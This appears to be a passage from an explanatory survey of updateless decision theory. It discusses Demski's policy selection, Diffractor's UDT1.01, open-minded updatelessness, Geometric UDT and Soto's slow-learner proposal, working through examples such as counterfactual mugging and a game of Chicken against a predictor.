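Demski suggested that the agent choose one policy for all the decisions within problem n. At decision i, the agent receives an observation O(n, i) and takes the action policy_n(O(n, i)). The observation can include the market state after some number of steps n_i and the agent's sensor readings. For example, an agent might pick a policy at step 16 and use it to place three bets, for which it observes the market states at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 respectively.

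He then asked whether the chosen policy could ever want to replace itself with another. He set aside cases where the agent only wants faster code for the same behaviour, or where Omega offers it a large reward for rewriting itself. Otherwise, he thought it likely that one could prove some kind of consistency over time. If the policy would rather be some other program Q, it can look up the market's beliefs about what Q would do and do that, without becoming Q.

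This argument works only if Q runs about as fast as the policy it would replace. If Q took a billion steps to choose each bet, the market at step 1,000 might be unable to predict what Q would do, and the policy could not copy it. Demski left limits on running time out of his algorithm but expected that a consistency theorem would need them, and nobody has published a proof of such a theorem.

Demski recognised that even a proof might not be very satisfying. An agent that commits to "even" for all three bets passes the test trivially, because it then never considers an alternative. By the second bet, the market may value "follow" at $95, but the agent doesn't act on this. A cleverer policy might examine other policies and copy the better ones, but we would want to know how it decides to do so. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still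 not want to replace itself, but he thought policy selection was unlikely to produce one.

### Whether consistency demands full updatelessness

A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argued that an AI won't keep a decision theory it would rather replace, so before meeting Omega it would rewrite itself to pay. The same reasoning applies to every other future problem, so the agent would rewrite itself once, into a program that judges everything by the agent's beliefs at the time of the rewrite. On this view, an agent that keeps revising its commitments has not yet noticed that it can make this single rewrite.

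According to *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, an agent that replaces itself in this way has no reason to be updateless about facts it already knew. If it had already computed the digit, rewriting itself to pay would only cost it $100. What it commits to also depends on its original decision theory. If Omega made its forecast before the rewrite, an agent that had counted only causal effects would refuse to pay, because the rewrite can't have caused the forecast. An agent that had treated its actions as evidence could still pay.

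The argument also assumes that today's beliefs are good enough to judge a successor. In the betting example, an agent relying on the early market would accept a rewrite that made it bet on even forever. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Demski replied to an imagined critic that an agent with a very broad prior would probably modify itself "out of ignorance". He also knew of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would choose to keep its own decision theory. He, Hsia and Rapoport later sketched some results of that kind, but these don't correct a bad early market.

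Policy selection provides partial updatelessness, but *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, reports increasing doubt that full updatelessness is achievable. The doubt came from considering what universal inductors, which receive no theorems, do in counterfactual mugging with a logical coin.

### UDT1.01

Diffractor began a series of posts in March 2024 on adapting updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. Under the algorithm in these posts, UDT1.01, the agent decides when the moment comes instead of fixing a policy once, but it uses an earlier self's beliefs to evaluate some effects of its action.

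*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* divides these effects into groups.

- For effects on the future, the agent uses its current beliefs.
- For effects on the past, such as a predictor's forecast, it uses the beliefs of the past self that expected to be affected by this decision.
- For effects on situations that might have arisen but didn't, it uses the beliefs of its latest self that didn't yet know which way things would go.
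- A correction term covers the special power of early commitments, which a later self would fail to take into account.

In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, one approach is for the agent to go back to its latest beliefs that still left the digit open. With earlier beliefs, it would be less informed and would prefer to commit later anyway. With later beliefs, it would treat the digit as settled. If the digit is even, the agent also can't consult a version of itself that found it to be odd, because there may be no fact about what that version would believe. The step at which the agent stops updating therefore depends on the fact it is reasoning about, whereas policy selection uses the same f for everything.

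A UDT1.01 agent can escape some bad commitments, because what it later learns about the direct consequences can outweigh the reasons for committing. Suppose Omega asks for $100 when the agent needs that money to close a deal worth $50,000. An agent that always paid Omega would lose the deal. A UDT1.01 agent refuses, because the $50,000 outweighs the $10,000 it would have received in an equally likely situation. The post compares this to breaking a promise made when one life was at stake, after learning that the whole world is at stake.

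The design has a precedent in infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of agents that plan for the worst case among many possible environments. When such an agent learns something, it keeps two extra numbers, the probability of having reached its present situation and the utility it expected from not reaching it. Suppose Omega asks for $100 after tossing an ordinary coin. The agent remembers that it had a 50% chance of being asked, and that an agent that pays would have received $10,000 on the other outcome. Paying has an expected value of $4,950, so the agent pays, as it would have chosen to before the toss.

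An agent can learn from experience that an action, such as refusing to reveal secrets, tends to help it in other situations without working out exactly how or where. UDT1.01 uses this to save computation. Tracking how behaviour in every situation affects every other takes about |A| × |O|^(2n) numbers, where |A| is the number of actions, |O| the number of possible observations and n the number of observations the agent will make. Tracking only the effects on expected utility takes about |A| × |O|^n. With two actions, two possible observations and n = 10, that is about 2,000 numbers instead of 2,000,000. The total still grows exponentially, and the post gives no principled way of grouping similar situations to reduce it further.

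The optimality claim for UDT1.01 rests on strong assumptions, and Diffractor could not get a logical inductor to work inside the design. Diffractor planned to present the algorithm in the eighth of ten posts, but by late 2025 the series page listed only the first five. So UDT1.01 does not yet solve the problem of bad early prices, since the earlier selves that an agent consults have those prices too.

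### Commitments that survive new ideas

An early market may also have no price for a possibility that matters. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) studies agents that become aware of possibilities they had never conceived of. A closed-minded agent keeps its commitment anyway, while an open-minded one works out which prior it should have started with, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that looks best under that prior, among those that fit what it has already done. This differs from ordinary updating because the agent changes its prior without conditioning it on what it has observed.

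In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first and knows her policy. If she would go straight whatever happens, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve when the predictor goes straight, it goes straight and she gets −1. A crash gives her −10. Alice therefore commits to going straight. Later she sees the predictor go straight, and only then realizes that some predictors are crazy and go straight no matter what. If p is the probability she should have given to a crazy predictor, her expected payoff is −10p from going straight and −1 from swerving, so she should swerve when p is above 10%. At 50%, keeping her commitment has an expected payoff of −5.

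Open-mindedness leaves Alice worse off against a normal predictor. The predictor can foresee that going straight will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it goes straight, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 that a closed-minded agent would have got. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be best by the revised prior and also immune to this kind of exploitation. They define one version of open-mindedness for each goal, and prefer the one that is best by the revised prior even though other agents can sometimes exploit it. They leave open how to choose the revised prior and how to handle logical uncertainty, the questions that most need answers for an early market.

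### Paying forever for a coin that has landed

Demski's case for open-mindedness starts with a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week, forever. Omega asks for $100 each time, always based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in every week that the agent would have paid. Judged by the original prior, each week's offer is as good as the first, so an updateless agent always pays, which costs it $5,200 a year. Demski expected many readers who would pay once to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

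Strange possibilities in the prior can also determine what an updateless agent does. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance of being on Earth and a 50% chance of being in a world of lizards who reward agents for being updateful. Paying in a single counterfactual mugging on Earth is then worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475. If the lizards pay $10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega, refusing is worth $5,000. The agent therefore refuses on Earth, even when it is clearly there.

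To prevent this, *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* considers a condition called Eventual Learning. As in policy selection, the agent chooses its policy at time t with the beliefs it had at some earlier time, but that earlier time moves forward without limit as t increases. The agent pays Omega until its lagging beliefs include the coin toss, then stops. If the lag is 100 weeks, it loses $10,000 in all. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the lagging beliefs never include the latest toss, so the agent can keep paying.

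The drawback is that the agent breaks commitments its earlier self would have kept, so it may want to rewrite itself before its delayed learning takes effect. Demski used Eventual Learning to show that an updateless agent can refuse to learn in ways that seem bad, but he didn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

In his imagined dialogue, people know which utility function an AI should have but have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates. An AI that became able to tell which candidate was right should clearly use that knowledge, especially if a compromise between them would be catastrophic. Demski's point was that people, like the AI, are still working out which prior they endorse. An early market distorted by one rich trader is a clear example of a prior that nobody would endorse. But the rule would still have to distinguish later prices that reveal a mistake in the prior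 from those that only show how the coin landed.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in November 2025, supplies the concrete proposal missing from his earlier essay. It divides the prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a bargain. If they fail to agree, the agent acts as an updateful agent would. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

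Suppose one policy gains 90 under one hypothesis and 1 under another, and a second policy gains 40 under both. With equal weights, the first policy has the higher average gain (45.5 against 40), but the second has the higher product of gains (1,600 against 90). Using the product therefore prevents a hypothesis that predicts enormous rewards from determining the whole policy, the way the lizard hypothesis did.

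The rule can make the agent give up good gambles. If the two outcomes of Omega's coin count as separate hypotheses, the deal has no benefit under the hypothesis in which the agent pays $100, so the rule can reject it. Demski noticed this difficulty in 2024 and suggested that the payment could be part of a larger bargain. The proposal also assumes a prior that is already divided into hypotheses. In a logical inductor's early market, traders set the prices, and we would still have to decide which traders count as parties to the bargain.

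The reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the shared aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. It lists the 2023 post and Demski's two essays, but no later work.

### A slow learner that advises a fast one

Soto's proposal stays closest to the original algorithm. He describes a small agent with little computing time that recommends policies for a large agent to follow far into the future. In policy selection, the small agent would give advice once per problem. In Soto's version it keeps learning, but much more slowly than the large agent. If the small agent recommends paying Omega, the large agent pays for a long time, but the small agent may eventually recommend something else.

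In the three bets, the small agent might recommend "even" for the first and have learned enough by the third to recommend "follow". The agent then makes the mistake on one or two bets instead of all three. But anyone can outlast the agent's commitments by waiting for the small agent to learn, and the designer still has to choose how slowly it learns.

Soto thinks this design describes real agents better than full updatelessness does. He sees people as collections of rules of thumb that happened to survive. Some of these rules are locally updateless, such as the urge to punish wrongdoers even when punishment brings no benefit. He doubts that processes like evolution would produce an agent that is updateless about everything. He also thinks any problem this design can't solve is unsolvable in principle, because of the trade-off between updating and not updating.

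A commenter disagreed about the trade-off, arguing that the agent can know as much as it likes, as long as it doesn't use knowledge of others' behaviour to decide how to respond to that behaviour. It should delay using such knowledge so that its reasoning stays simple enough for weaker agents to follow. This delay would help in Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent's simple early reasoning happens to be good. It would not help the agent that committed to "even", whose early reasoning was just as simple and easy to predict.
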